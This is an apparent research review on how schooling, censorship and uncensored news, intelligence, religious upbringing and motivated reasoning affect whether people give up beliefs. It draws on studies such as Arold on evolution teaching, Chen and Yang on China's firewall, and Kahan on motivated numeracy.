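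The survey had no question about what respondents' parents had taught them about evolution. Some Evangelical parents accept it, and their children may account for some of the 17.6-point gain. If so, the gain was even smaller among children whose parents firmly taught them that evolution is false.

The gain varied more by place and race than by religion, and both differences are significant. It was 55.4 points for people who grew up in urban areas and 12.9 for those from rural areas. It was 70.6 points for Black adults and 17.0 for white adults. The 70.6-point estimate is probably too high, because it rests on 330 people and would be an extraordinary gain for one topic in one school subject. White adults made up about 70% of the sample, so their 17-point gain may be a better guide than the overall figure to what most pupils gained.

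### Changing one belief and keeping the religion

Arold found that teaching evolution had no statistically significant effect on any of 13 measures of religion, including belief in God, churchgoing and prayer. This counts against some opponents' fear that it undermines faith. But the survey is too small to rule out a moderate effect. The estimate for belief in God is a fall of 2 points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 21 to a rise of 17.

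School lessons can affect religiousness. *The Long Reach of Religious Education* summarises research on German states that, from the 1970s, stopped requiring religious instruction and let pupils take ethics instead. Pupils affected by the change were 2.9 percentage points less likely to be religious as adults, a persuasion rate of 6%. If the American effect on religion were equally small, Arold's survey could not have detected it.

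Many people may have accepted evolution partly because they could do so without giving up their religion. A Methodist who comes to accept evolution can keep going to the same church, whereas someone who leaves the Amish risks losing their family. People have more to lose in a church that treats creation as a test of faith, though teachers may be able to ease the conflict. Aini, Barnes and colleagues (2024) found in *Teaching evolution with conflict reduction practices increases acceptance* that biology students accepted evolution more often when the teaching emphasised that it is compatible with religion. An instructor might, for example, mention religious leaders who accept evolution.

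Together these results are good evidence that a lack of criticism helps false beliefs last. In the states that taught evolution, criticism from one source, for a few hours a week in one school year, probably changed what a substantial minority of pupils went on to believe. In *Do School Curricula Matter to Students in the Long Run?* (2023), Arold suggests that schooling might have even larger effects on less controversial topics. The effects could also be smaller, because children hear about uncontroversial topics from many other people, so the school has less to add.

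The pupils were about 14 when they studied evolution, which is when the impressionable years for voting begin, according to Ghitza and colleagues. No state taught evolution thoroughly to six-year-olds while its neighbours waited until high school, so Arold's results cannot show whether criticism at a younger age would have worked better, or whether the same course at 25 would have worked as well.

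### Children outside the public schools

The standards never applied to private schools, so Arold used their pupils for another placebo test. Among 3,160 private school pupils, fuller coverage of evolution in the state standards raised the share of correct answers on the topic by an estimated 0.3 points. The true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 12, so we can't tell from this test whether private pupils differed from public ones.

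The survey of adults did not record what kind of school people had attended, so the 33.3-point gain is an average over everyone who grew up in a state, including people taught at home. If a tenth of the whole group were outside the public schools and the reforms had no effect on them, the gain for the rest would be 33.3 ÷ 0.9 = 37 points.

The children with the most sheltered upbringings are the least likely to have been in a public school biology class. Amish children, for example, leave school before they reach it. Other parents who object to evolution can choose a religious school or homeschool, which is much easier than moving to another state. Some may do so when a state expands evolution teaching, and the reform will then miss children who hear no other criticism of their beliefs. Nobody knows how such children would respond to a good biology course. The nearest estimate is the 17.6-point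 gain among people from Evangelical homes, but that group includes both those who took the lessons and those whose parents kept them away.

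## Chinese students, new textbooks and the uncensored internet

American pupils in states that taught evolution heard the case for it in compulsory classes. In China, the government writes the politics textbooks and blocks many of the foreign sources that contradict them, so students who want to hear criticism have to look for it. Two studies examined students at highly selective universities in Beijing. One measured whether new textbooks changed students' political views, and the other gave students a free way to bypass the censorship and recorded how they used it.

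### A new politics curriculum

Between 2004 and 2010 the Chinese government replaced the high school politics curriculum, a few provinces at a time. The Ministry of Education wanted schooling to give pupils "a correct worldview." Everyone who started high school in the year their province switched used the new books for all three years. Pupils one year ahead kept the old ones until they left, because each university entrance exam tested only one of the two curricula. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues could therefore use Arold's method in *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), with Chinese provinces in place of American states.

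The word "democracy" appears 11 times in the old textbooks and 282 times in the new ones. "Election" rose from 2 to 120, while "market economy" fell from 208 to 67. Pupils now read that political participation is orderly only under the leadership of the Communist Party, and that markets left to themselves cause waste and wide income gaps.

In spring 2013 the researchers surveyed 1,954 undergraduates at Peking University who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. About two-thirds had used the new books. The table shows how their views differed from those of students who had used the old books, after allowing for province and year group.

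| Attitude or behaviour | Effect of new curriculum (standard deviations) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | +0.25 | Yes |
| Belief that China is democratic | +0.21 | Yes |
| Avoidance of stocks and bonds | +0.21 | Yes |
| Belief that officials are public-spirited and bribery is rarer | +0.16 | Yes |
| Doubt about ordinary people's political judgement | +0.16 | Borderline |
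| Political activity, such as voting | +0.08 | No |
| Inclusive view of ethnic minorities | +0.06 | No |
| Support for protecting the environment | −0.16 | No |

These effects are modest. Trust in local government, for example, rose by 0.23 on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one student in four moving up a point. Students who had used the new books were 9 percentage points less likely to say that a market economy is always preferable. Trust in banks, charities and people in general did not change, so the books do not seem to have made students more trusting overall. The government had wanted pupils to care more about the environment, but if anything they cared less.

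Students might have been giving the answers they had learned for the exam, but the researchers took most of their questions from existing opinion surveys, and the answers varied widely. For example, 65% of students rated their trust in local government at 3 out of 5 or lower. The results were much the same among science students, for whom the politics exam counted for little, although the effect on views of markets was no longer significant. A follow-up survey on paper reached 347 students who had ignored the first one. Their results went in the same direction as the original results on 8 of the 12 measures but were quite different for political activity and for doubt about ordinary people's judgement.

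The students had left school one to four years earlier, and the older ones showed the effects too. The effects had lasted even though the students attended a university with a reputation for liberal views, but the same government still controlled the news around them.

Most of these attitudes are not simply true or false, but how often people have to pay bribes is a question of fact. Students who differed only in their textbooks gave somewhat different answers about the same country, so at least one group must have been wrong on average, although all of them had excelled at school. The study did not include weaker students for comparison. Strong students may have absorbed more of the textbook than others would, or the critical ones who choose Peking University may have resisted it more.

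Both groups of pupils used official textbooks, so this study cannot show how hearing criticism of the government would have affected them. The second study comes closer to testing this.

### The offer of a way past the censors

China blocks Google, Facebook, the BBC, *The New York Times* and many other foreign sites through the Great Firewall, which has operated since 2003. Software that gets round it is fairly easy to buy. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018), who had both worked on the textbook study, gave such software to randomly chosen students. The figures below come from the 2018 version, and the published article, Chen and Yang (2019), has the same four main results.

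In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing, one of them among the best in the country. Of these, 331 were already using software of this kind, and the researchers left them out of the random assignment. The other 1,476 formed four groups:

- 313 students received a free 18-month subscription to a premium service worth $25 a month.
- 650 received the subscription and also four months of encouragement to read foreign news.
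- 328 received the encouragement but no subscription, so they could not open the sites it recommended.
- 185 received neither.

The encouragement began with two months of newsletters that introduced students to blocked news sites and pointed out that foreign outlets often report sensitive events differently. Over the next two months, students received four quizzes, each of which paid $2.50 for a correct answer. They could find the answers within a couple of minutes on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*, which has no paywall.

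The service logged every foreign site that students visited. The researchers also surveyed the students before the experiment, after six months and after 18 months, when 1,372 of the original 1,807 took part.

Of the 313 students who received a free subscription and no encouragement, only 55% ever activated it. More than a quarter of those who did then stopped using it or used it rarely. The active users spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mostly on sites other than news, such as Google and YouTube. Fewer than 5% of them, or about six students at most, regularly visited foreign news sites.

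The newsletters alone did not get students reading either, but the quizzes did. While the quizzes ran, students who had activated the service spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*, up from almost nothing. They kept reading after the payments stopped, through the remaining 13 months of the experiment. Over that period, the encouragement added 6.7 minutes a week among active users. This is not much time, but paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes a week on the newspaper's site. The encouraged students also used Wikipedia more, although nobody had asked them to.

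When the free subscriptions ended, the researchers offered a discounted renewal at $4.50 a month. About 23% of the encouraged students paid for it, compared with under 1% of those who had never had access. Including students who planned to buy other software, 52% of the encouraged group and about 21% of those who had received only the subscription were likely to keep their access. The subscription-only students presumably wanted it for Google, social media and entertainment.

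### What changed after students read foreign news

At the end of the experiment, students who had received both access and encouragement correctly answered about 0.9 more of the seven questions about recent events that Chinese media had censored. They did no better on events that Chinese media had covered. They were also 42% more likely than other students to have heard of protests in Greater China over the past decade, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014. Almost nobody in any group claimed to have heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution," which the researchers had invented to detect guessing.

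Their political views had changed too. Trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, a fall of about a fifth. Satisfaction with the government's handling of the economy and of politics was about 1.3 points lower. About 21% of the other students planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, and the share was 13.5 percentage points higher in the encouraged group. The encouraged students were no more likely to join protests or vote in local elections.

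These are large changes for a few minutes of reading a week. Some of the effect may have come from social media, where the logs could not show which pages students opened. The effect also looks smaller when all the survey measures are combined, with the typical encouraged student moving from the 47th percentile to the 55th in a ranking of all participants. Still, it was much larger than the effect of the new textbooks, with a median persuasion rate of about 45%, compared with 8% in the curriculum study.

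The changes tended to be larger among students who had known less about sensitive events and among those who had started with a better opinion of the government. One would not expect this if their views had been entrenched, though the researchers advise caution because they compared many subgroups. The students were also all at about the age when political views seem most open to change, so the results may not apply to older people.

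Some of the encouraged students' beliefs became less accurate. Asked in spring 2017 to predict where the Shanghai stock index would end the year, these students guessed about 3,046 on average, some 317 points below the students who had not read foreign news. The index closed at 3,307, closer to the other group's guess. The encouraged students also became too optimistic about American growth. Foreign newspapers report more of what Chinese censors remove, but they have their own emphasis, which readers can pick up along with the facts.

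Knowledge spread slowly. When one student in a four-person room read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Sharing may be slow even without censorship, since a study of Harvard students found a sharing rate of about 10% for politically neutral information. Students can't ask about an event they have never heard of, and those who know about it may assume that everyone else does too. Students who already had the software also tended to live together, with about three-quarters sharing a room with another user, compared with 27% of other students.

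Chen and Yang used these rates to estimate how many students would know about the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore wealth that Chinese censors suppressed. Giving every student free access would raise the share by only 3 percentage points, and encouraging them all as well would raise it by another 30, to 98%.

### Why so few students looked

The cost and effort of access do not seem to explain why nearly half of the students who received only the subscription never activated it. The subscription was free, took less than a minute to set up and then ran automatically. In the same lottery, the researchers gave 100 students a free account with Youku, a Chinese video service, and 86% activated it within a week, so students were evidently willing to claim a free gift they wanted.

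Fear of punishment is harder to rule out. The students knew that the service logged their browsing, but 77% of the men and 62% of the women who used it looked at pornography at least once. This shows they were not very worried about the logs, although pornography is less politically risky than foreign news. The quizzes are better evidence against fear, because a $2.50 payment would do little to overcome a real fear of the authorities, and students kept reading after the payments stopped.

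The researchers also checked whether students hid their opinions in the survey. They asked half the students directly whether they completely trusted the central government. They gave the other half a list of five statements, this one and four harmless ones, and asked only how many they agreed with, so nobody could tell what any individual thought. The share who did not completely trust the government was 69% by the first method and 70% by the second. Students were apparently frank with researchers, though they may have been more careful with roommates.

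The logs do not fit well with the idea that the students lacked interest in politics. The encouraged students more than doubled their reading in the week the Panama Papers story broke, and again when Donald Trump, then president-elect, spoke by phone to the president of Taiwan. But the reading may have created some of this interest.

Chen and Yang's explanation is that students underestimated what foreign news would tell them. More than 99% knew that China censors the internet, but they did not know how much they were missing. In the first survey, students who already had the software expected to learn more from foreign coverage than the others did. Students who received both the encouragement and the subscription raised their estimates during the experiment, and came to trust foreign outlets more and domestic ones less. Those who received only the encouragement did not change their views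 of the media, so the newsletters alone cannot explain these shifts.

People raised under censorship may therefore not look for criticism even when it is free, because nothing in their experience suggests it is worth the trouble. Their low opinion of foreign outlets could come from never having read them. It could also come from government campaigns against the Western press, which would put them partly in an echo chamber.

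The experiment cannot separate this from other explanations. Students may have been putting off the effort of visiting an unfamiliar site for the first time, or the quizzes may have started a habit. Every student also received the newsletters before the quizzes, so it is unclear whether the quizzes would have worked as well alone. Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look." The newsletters did that, but they had little effect until the researchers paid students to look.

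High ability did not make most students look for foreign news. At the stronger university, 78% of participants had no software for getting past the firewall when the study began, and across the whole experiment, hardly any of the students who received it free without encouragement used it for news. The 22% who already had it are a larger share than the 3.4% at the other university or the roughly 3% of Chinese internet users who regularly bought such tools, which might mean that able people are more likely to seek out uncensored sources. But the students who had the software also came from richer and better connected families, and the second university's sample was not representative because political pressure cut recruitment short. Neither study compared students by test score.

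### Later evidence

More recent research supports the distinction between having access to the uncensored internet and encountering criticism there. Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, surveyed 1,667 people who regularly get round the firewall. The most popular ready-made services, which users call "airports", cost them a median of $2.80 a month, and the attractions included ChatGPT and Netflix. When the researchers tested 15 of these services, nine blocked some overseas news sites, so a person can pay to get past the government's censorship and still be unable to open some foreign news sites. The respondents came mostly from online communities devoted to avoiding censorship, so they probably care about it more than most users do.

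People do make an effort to regain access to something they already value. The government blocked Instagram in September 2014, and Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that many users responded by getting software to bypass the block. Many of them then visited other blocked sites for the first time. Children who grow up after a site is blocked have no such loss to react to.

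Censorship may also come to seem ordinary. Tony Zirui Yang (2025) argues in *Normalization of Censorship* that when a government removes everyday material as well as political material, people see censorship as less severe and object to it less. But *Knowing Is Disturbing*, which drew on a survey experiment and 50 interviews, found that Chinese citizens who learned about digital surveillance and censorship felt much less positive emotion, though only slightly more negative emotion.

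Foreign news does not always lower support for the government. An article in Sixth Tone reports that Chinese students who follow foreign media are less satisfied with the country's situation, but dissatisfied students may be more likely to seek it out. In *Information from Abroad*, Huang and Yeh (2019) let some participants choose what to read and assigned articles to others at random. Among people who chose foreign articles, reading positive ones about foreign countries improved opinions of China, apparently because realistic reporting corrected an overly rosy picture of life abroad. Huang told the Asia Society that censoring foreign media "could be counterproductive" for the government. Chen and Yang's students read one newspaper with extensive critical coverage of China, so their change of view partly reflects that newspaper's coverage.

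Moving beyond the firewall does not guarantee exposure to uncensored news either. Qin (2023), in *Staying Tuned for Censored Information Sources?*, used media diaries and interviews to study 17 mainland students in Hong Kong before the national security law of 2020 took effect there. Hong Kong still had newspapers and broadcasters with a wide range of political views, but mainland students tended to stay with the censored sources they had used at home. Qin attributes this to habit, mostly mainland friends, and the students' sense of identity. Migrants from uncensored countries also keep following news from home, so censorship is not the whole explanation. With only 17 students, the study can't show how common each influence is.

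## Intelligence and leaving a childhood religion

Neither Beijing study compared people by test score, but psychologists have been giving people intelligence tests and asking about their faith since 1928. On average, higher scorers are slightly less religious. More intelligent people may therefore be more likely to leave their childhood religion, but a correlation among adults cannot establish that.

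### The size of the correlation

*The relation between intelligence and religiosity* (Zuckerman, Silberman and Hall, 2013) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 63 studies. Among college students and the general population, the average correlation between intelligence and strength of religious belief was −0.24. A correlation of −1 would mean that belief fell by the same amount with every one-point rise in intelligence score.

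In *The Negative Intelligence–Religiosity Relation*, Zuckerman, Li and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis with 83 studies and removed those likely to distort the average. Six, for example, had compared only people at opposite extremes, which inflated the correlation to −0.42. Others had used school grades instead of an ability test, or churchgoing instead of belief. The correlation was negative in 59 of the remaining 62 studies. For students and adults, it was between −0.20 and −0.23. The −0.23 figure corrects for students varying less in ability than the whole population, which makes the correlation look weaker.

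A correlation of −0.2 is small. If both traits follow a bell curve and we pick two adults at random, the one with the higher test score will be less religious about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated. The less religious half of adults will have an average IQ about five points higher than the more religious half. Ability accounts for about 4% of the variation in belief.

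Larger meta-analyses give a weaker average correlation. *Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations* (Dürlinger and Pietschnig, 2022) found −0.14 across 105 samples and 201,457 people. That average includes teenagers, and the correlation for adults outside college was −0.18, close to the earlier estimates. A 2026 paper, *The negative intelligence-religiosity link may be differentiated according to cognitive test g-loadings*, also reports −0.14, from 126 samples. One correction for possible unpublished studies weakens this to −0.08, although other checks in the same paper suggest little bias.

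Webster and Duffy argued from the 2013 data that the link existed only among women and only in studies from before 2010. Zuckerman and colleagues answered with four large studies of 25,293 people, in which the average correlation was −0.17 for men and −0.16 for women. In studies published from 2011 onwards it was −0.18. Dutton, te Nijenhuis and colleagues (2019), in *The Myth of the Stupid Believer*, doubted that the link involves general intelligence, the ability that all intelligence tests have in common. Results in the 2026 paper suggest that it does, because the correlation was −0.12 in studies that used a single test and −0.20 in those that used nine or more, though this trend fell just short of statistical significance.

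The link is much weaker among people below college age, at −0.07 in the 2020 analysis and −0.04 in the 2022 one. We would expect this if children start with their parents' beliefs, whatever their intelligence, and the more intelligent ones move away from them later. That pattern would also fit the twin studies, in which the family's influence on religiousness shrank after adolescence. But the teenagers and adults in these meta-analyses are different people, so the comparison does not show that anyone's beliefs changed.

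### Literal belief and spirituality

A person can give up one part of a religion and keep the rest. Lewis, Ritchie and Bates (2011), in *The relationship between intelligence and multiple domains of religious belief*, asked 2,307 American adults about six aspects of religion and tested their memory, reasoning, speed and verbal fluency. The participants' average age was about 48, and nearly all were Christians or had no religion.

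| Aspect of religion | Example of what the questions covered | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentalism | Whether the Bible is the actual word of God | −0.25 |
| Private practice | How often the person prays in private | −0.15 |
| Identification | How closely the person identifies with their religious group | −0.14 |
| Support | Whether the person looks to God for strength | −0.10 |
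| Mindfulness | Whether faith makes the person try to listen better | −0.09 |
| Spirituality | How spiritual the person is | −0.05 |

Lewis and colleagues then allowed for age, sex, education and openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination. Intelligence was still most strongly linked with fundamentalism, but the link was only −0.13, about half its size when they left education out. The links with the other aspects of religion were all weaker than −0.10, and the one with spirituality was too small to distinguish from zero.

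The 2026 paper includes a similar result from a survey of Americans born in the early 1980s. The survey question about religion most strongly related to ability was whether people should obey religious teachings exactly as written.

These results suggest that ability is more closely related to how literally people take their religion than to whether they have one. Someone from a church that teaches a young Earth could come to read Genesis as a metaphor, join a more liberal church and remain a Christian, much as the pupils in Arold's study came to accept evolution without becoming measurably less religious. But Lewis and colleagues did not ask what their participants had believed as children, and they measured fundamentalism with only two questions.

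### Why the correlation does not prove that able people leave

A correlation of −0.2 between intelligence and religiosity could arise even if nobody left a religion. Suppose half of a group of 1,000 adults score above average on an intelligence test. Of these 500 higher scorers, 300 grew up without a religion, compared with 200 of the 500 lower scorers. Everyone keeps the religion, or lack of one, that they grew up with. Then 40% of the higher scorers and 60% of the lower scorers are religious, and the correlation is exactly −0.2. This could happen if parents who score well on tests tend to be less religious and pass on both traits.

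Years of education explain very little of the link between intelligence and weaker religious belief, although able people tend to study for longer and may hear more criticism of religion at university. In the studies that recorded education, Zuckerman and colleagues found that allowing for it weakened the correlation between intelligence and belief only from −0.20 to −0.18. The correlation between education and belief, −0.07, disappeared once they allowed for intelligence.

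Years of education are a crude measure because they do not distinguish a seminary from a physics department. Zuckerman and colleagues also describe two studies that followed the same people over time. Both found that people became less religious as they got more education, although educated people as a group were no less religious than others. Philip Schwadel, who ran one of the studies, suggested that religious young people are more likely to go to college, which hides their later decline when educated people are compared with others.

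Intelligent people may also end up with less religious friends and colleagues, and stop practising because nobody around them does. A survey that records only a test score and belief in God cannot distinguish them from people who reasoned their way out of religion. The general decline of religion in Western countries creates the same problem. If intelligent people tend to adopt new attitudes earlier, they will be less religious than others while the change is spreading, whatever their reasons. The correlation between intelligence and lower religiosity should then eventually shrink as others catch up, but Zuckerman and colleagues found no evidence that it has weakened in recent years.

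Another explanation is that intelligent people are less likely to conform. Nonconformists will tend to be unbelievers in a mostly religious country, but in a mostly secular one the same trait could make some of them religious. Most of the studies come from the West, mainly the United States, so they are a poor test of this. Zuckerman and colleagues say that their results do not apply to Eastern religions such as Buddhism and Hinduism.

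### Ability, education and the family's religion

A better test would measure ability and family religion in childhood and belief in adulthood. *On intelligence education and religious beliefs* (Ganzach, Ellis and Gotlibovski, 2013) came close, with 5,432 people from an American survey. Participants took an ability test in 1997, when they were about 15, and one of their parents reported how often she had been to church in the past year. In 2008, when they were about 26, they answered five questions about religion and were scored from 0 to 100.

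After adjusting for the parent's churchgoing and the person's education, age, sex and ethnic background, people who had scored one standard deviation higher on the ability test were about 7 points less religious eleven years later. The link is therefore not only due to able children having less religious parents. But one question about a parent's churchgoing is a rough measure of a religious upbringing, so the adjustment probably misses some of the differences between families.

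On average, education made no difference once Ganzach and colleagues allowed for ability. But its effect depended on the family, and so, to a lesser degree, did the effect of ability. Measured in standard deviations, the estimates were roughly:

effect of education on religiousness = 0.00 + 0.05 × parent's churchgoing

effect of ability on religiousness = −0.22 + 0.04 × parent's churchgoing

Parents' churchgoing is measured in standard deviations from the average. People with more education were slightly more religious if their parents often went to church and slightly less religious if their parents rarely did. These effects were tiny. Among people whose parents went often, an extra 2.7 years of education went with a religiosity score about 2 points higher out of 100.

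Ability lowered religiousness by 0.18 standard deviations in devout families and by 0.25 in families where the parent rarely went to church. The second formula gives a fall of 0.15 even for a child whose parent went to church every day.

Ganzach and colleagues suggest that children from religious families tend to get an education that is sympathetic to religion. More able children stay in education longer, so they get more of it, which offsets part of the effect of ability. The survey did not record what kind of education people had, so this is a guess. Being religious could also lead young people to study for longer.

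A survey of 2,707 adults of all ages showed a similar pattern. It measured ability with a ten-word vocabulary test and religiousness by how close people felt to God. The results were weaker, probably because both measures were so short. These adults also had to recall how often their parents went to services.

There are two reasons to be careful with the main result. Nobody asked the 15-year-olds what they believed, so a 26-year-old who scored low on religious belief may have lost their faith or never had any. The 2026 meta-analysis also includes a new analysis of the same survey, which found an average correlation of −0.06 between ability and religious belief, compared with −0.30 before adjustments in the paper by Ganzach and colleagues. The new analysis averaged results from twelve short tests, with as few as 286 people taking one of them, while Ganzach and colleagues used one combined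 score. The combined score should be more reliable, but the gap between the two correlations is surprisingly wide.

### Credible displays

Children can also judge how sincerely their parents believe what they teach. Researchers who study how culture spreads use the term "credibility-enhancing displays" for behaviour that gives others good reason to think a person really holds a belief. A mother who tells her son that God exists but never prays gives him little evidence that she means it. If she fasts, gives away part of her income and spends every Sunday morning in church, her sacrifices would make little sense if she didn't believe.

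Gervais, Najle and Caluori, in *The Origins of Religious Disbelief* (2021), compared the influence of credible displays and analytic thinking on disbelief in a nationally representative sample of 1,417 American adults. Participants reported how much the people who raised them had attended services, set a good religious example and made personal sacrifices for their religion. They also answered nine reasoning questions with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known example of such a question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

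Scores on such questions reflect both ability and the habit of checking one's first thought. They therefore measure willingness to question one's own views more closely than ordinary intelligence test scores do. Zuckerman and colleagues found that controlling for them weakened the correlation between intelligence and religious belief from −0.20 to −0.11.

Seeing few credible displays of faith in childhood predicted disbelief about twice as strongly as analytic thinking did, with standardised effects of 0.28 and 0.13 after allowing for politics, education, personality and other traits. Gervais and colleagues estimated a 31% chance of being an atheist for someone who had seen as few displays as possible but was otherwise typical, and a 20% chance for an otherwise typical person with a perfect score on the reasoning questions.

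Analytic thinking also mattered only in some families. Its effect on disbelief was 0.26 among people who had seen the fewest credible displays and −0.01 among those who had seen the most. Among people with visibly devout parents, the more analytic were no more likely to be unbelievers.

This is the best evidence in this research that a strong religious upbringing can cancel out the effect of good reasoning. It goes further than Ganzach and colleagues' results, where able people from devout families were still less religious than others from such families. The two groups measured different things, but both found that reasoning or ability made less difference in more religious families.

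But many of the unbelievers in the survey may never have left a religion. Someone whose parents never prayed may never have believed in God. Since 81% of the sample did believe, the people with such parents whom analytic thinking seems to have affected may have been rejecting their neighbours' religion rather than their parents'.

The answers about parents also come from memory, so they are open to the same doubt as Pew's figures on religious households. Gervais and colleagues add that genes may explain part of the similarity between parents and children. Credible displays of faith also don't show that an upbringing was sheltered. Parents who go to church every week may have atheist friends and discuss those friends' arguments at dinner, and the researchers didn't ask about that.

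### Financial security in childhood

Studies of people who began as believers show more clearly who leaves. *The longitudinal associations of material security and belief in God*, by Martin Lang and two colleagues, used a survey that followed young American Christians from adolescence into adulthood. According to Petrova's *Financial security in childhood predicts a later loss of religious faith* (2026), the study focused on about 2,800 who were 13 to 17 in 2002 and believed in God. The survey asked them about that belief three more times, until about 2013.

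About 5% of those from the least financially secure homes no longer believed in God by their mid-twenties, compared with 11% from the most secure. Most people in both groups had therefore kept their faith, at least as measured by this simple question. The researchers measured security by household income when the teenagers joined the survey, and allowed for parents' education, ethnic background, sex, age and denomination. They see the result as moderate support for the theory that people need religion less when their lives are safe, because a congregation offers help in hard times and faith offers comfort.

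Parents' religious practice was a far stronger predictor than income of whether children kept their faith. This agrees with the findings of Gervais and colleagues, but here the evidence did not depend on what grown children remembered. The young people's own education did not meaningfully predict a loss of belief.

Gervais and colleagues had found that feeling secure made no difference to belief, but they asked adults how secure they felt at the time, not how well off their childhood homes had been. They suggested that security might work across generations, because comfortable parents practise less and their children, who see fewer credible displays of faith, believe less. Lang's team found that income still predicted a loss of faith after allowing for parents' religious attendance, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

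Many of the study's participants dropped out, and the researchers had to estimate the missing answers statistically. The adjustments Petrova lists also do not include the teenagers' ability. Children from richer homes score higher on ability tests on average, so part of the apparent effect of income could be an effect of ability, or the reverse.

### Able people who stay

Many people who have left a religion say they reasoned their way out. In *New psychology research identifies a robust predictor of atheism in adulthood* (Dolan, 2021), Gervais says he is always struck by how poorly these accounts match the survey results. He does not know whether people are wrong about their own histories or whether the surveys measure reasoning badly.

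Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, has described intelligence helping people keep their childhood religion. He grew up in a Modern Orthodox Jewish family and gave up the religion. In a 2007 essay, *Avoiding Your Belief's Real Weak Points*, he wrote that the educated Orthodox Jews he knew were free to raise objections and admired clever answers. A rabbi might bring up the conflict between Genesis and the Big Bang in a sermon because he had an ingenious way to reconcile them. Yudkowsky thought that such people questioned their faith only where they already knew they could defend it, and did not dwell on harder problems, such as why a good God would kill the firstborn children of Egypt.

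In his account, intelligence made the religion harder to leave, because intelligent people could defend it better and felt more confident after each defence. He recalled in a later essay that when he argued against Judaism as a child, his parents told him that logic had limits and that he would see the truth when he had more experience. As far as he knew, only he and a great-uncle in his extended family had left the religion.

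This is one man's testimony about people he disagreed with, written after he had left the religion. He could observe what his relatives said but not why they found it convincing. His account cannot show how common this kind of reasoning is, or whether less able believers reason the same way with simpler arguments. It does offer one way to explain how a family could have many able members, almost none of whom left the religion.

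A religious person could accept everything Yudkowsky observed and reply that able believers may stay because they have good reasons. Jewish scholars have discussed the difficulties in the Torah for many centuries, so someone who raises an old objection may find that it already has a good answer. The death of the firstborn is not a hidden problem either, since Jewish families retell the story every Passover, and many spill drops of wine in sorrow for the Egyptians. Defending a belief against an objection is not in itself a sign of self-deception, since scientists also try to explain an awkward result before they give up a theory that has worked well.

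Surveys cannot settle this disagreement, because they measure whether people believe, not whether their beliefs are true. A more useful test would examine how intelligent believers treat arguments they have no wish to defend. If an Orthodox scholar accepts an ingenious harmonisation of Genesis with physics but dismisses an equally ingenious argument from a Hindu or a Mormon, that would support Yudkowsky's explanation. If the scholar judges them all by the same standard and still finds the Jewish answers stronger, that would support the religious explanation. None of these researchers ran such a test.

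## Skilled reasoners and unwelcome political evidence

If Yudkowsky is right about his relatives, intelligence can make a false belief harder to give up, because a clever person is better at answering objections. Psychologists have tested a similar idea on politics, where it is easy to find evidence that one group of adults will welcome and another will not. They use the term motivated reasoning for judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome.

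The best-known experiment appears in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, and three colleagues wanted to know why Americans disagree about factual questions such as whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. One explanation is that many people don't understand the evidence, in which case the best reasoners should disagree least. The other is that people interpret evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing with their own side. Good reasoners would then disagree at least as much as everyone else, and perhaps more, because they are better at finding such interpretations.

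### A problem about skin cream

Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults nine questions on numeracy, which covers both mathematical ability and the habit of thinking carefully about numbers. Each participant also read about an invented study. In one version, medical researchers had given a new cream to some patients with a rash and not to others, and after two weeks had counted how many in each group got better or worse. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, give the four numbers:

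| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better than people who didn't, or more likely to get worse. At a glance the cream seems to work, because 223 users got better and only 75 got worse. But many untreated patients also got better. It is just as misleading to compare the 223 users who improved with the 107 non-users who did, because there were more than twice as many users. The calculation has to compare shares:

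with the cream: 223 ÷ (223 + 75) = 75% got better

without the cream: 107 ÷ (107 + 21) = 84% got better

The patients who used the cream did worse. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that either shortcut would give the wrong answer. For other participants, they swapped the column headings, so the cream helped but the shortcuts made it look harmful.

Across the whole experiment, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer out of two, worse than they would have done by guessing. On the skin-cream versions, even the more numerate half were right only 48% of the time, while about the top tenth in numeracy were right 75% of the time.

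### The same numbers about guns

The other participants read that a city government was considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. Researchers had counted how many cities with and without such a ban had more crime, and how many had less, in the next year. The table contained the same four numbers. In one version, 223 of the cities with a ban had less crime and 75 had more, so the ban seemed to work at a glance, but the full calculation showed that it had backfired. The other version swapped the headings, which reversed both conclusions.

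Kahan and colleagues compared people who answered seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly with those who answered three. The table shows how much more likely the higher scorers were to read the gun data correctly, in percentage points.

| Participant's politics | When the right answer suited their politics | When it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 points | 11 points |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 points | 3 points |

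Numeracy helped people find the right answer when it suited their politics, but when it contradicted their politics, the benefit was too small to distinguish from zero. As a result, the political gap was wider among the more numerate. People whose politics the right answer suited were more likely to find it than people whose politics it contradicted, by 25 percentage points among those with low numeracy scores and 45 among those with high scores. Liberals and conservatives did equally well on the skin cream problem.

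The researchers propose that people do the full calculation only when they dislike the quick answer. A numerate liberal looks again and finds the mistake if a gun ban seems at first glance to have raised crime, but doesn't look again if the ban seems to have cut crime. A less numerate liberal may also want to look again but is less able to find the mistake.

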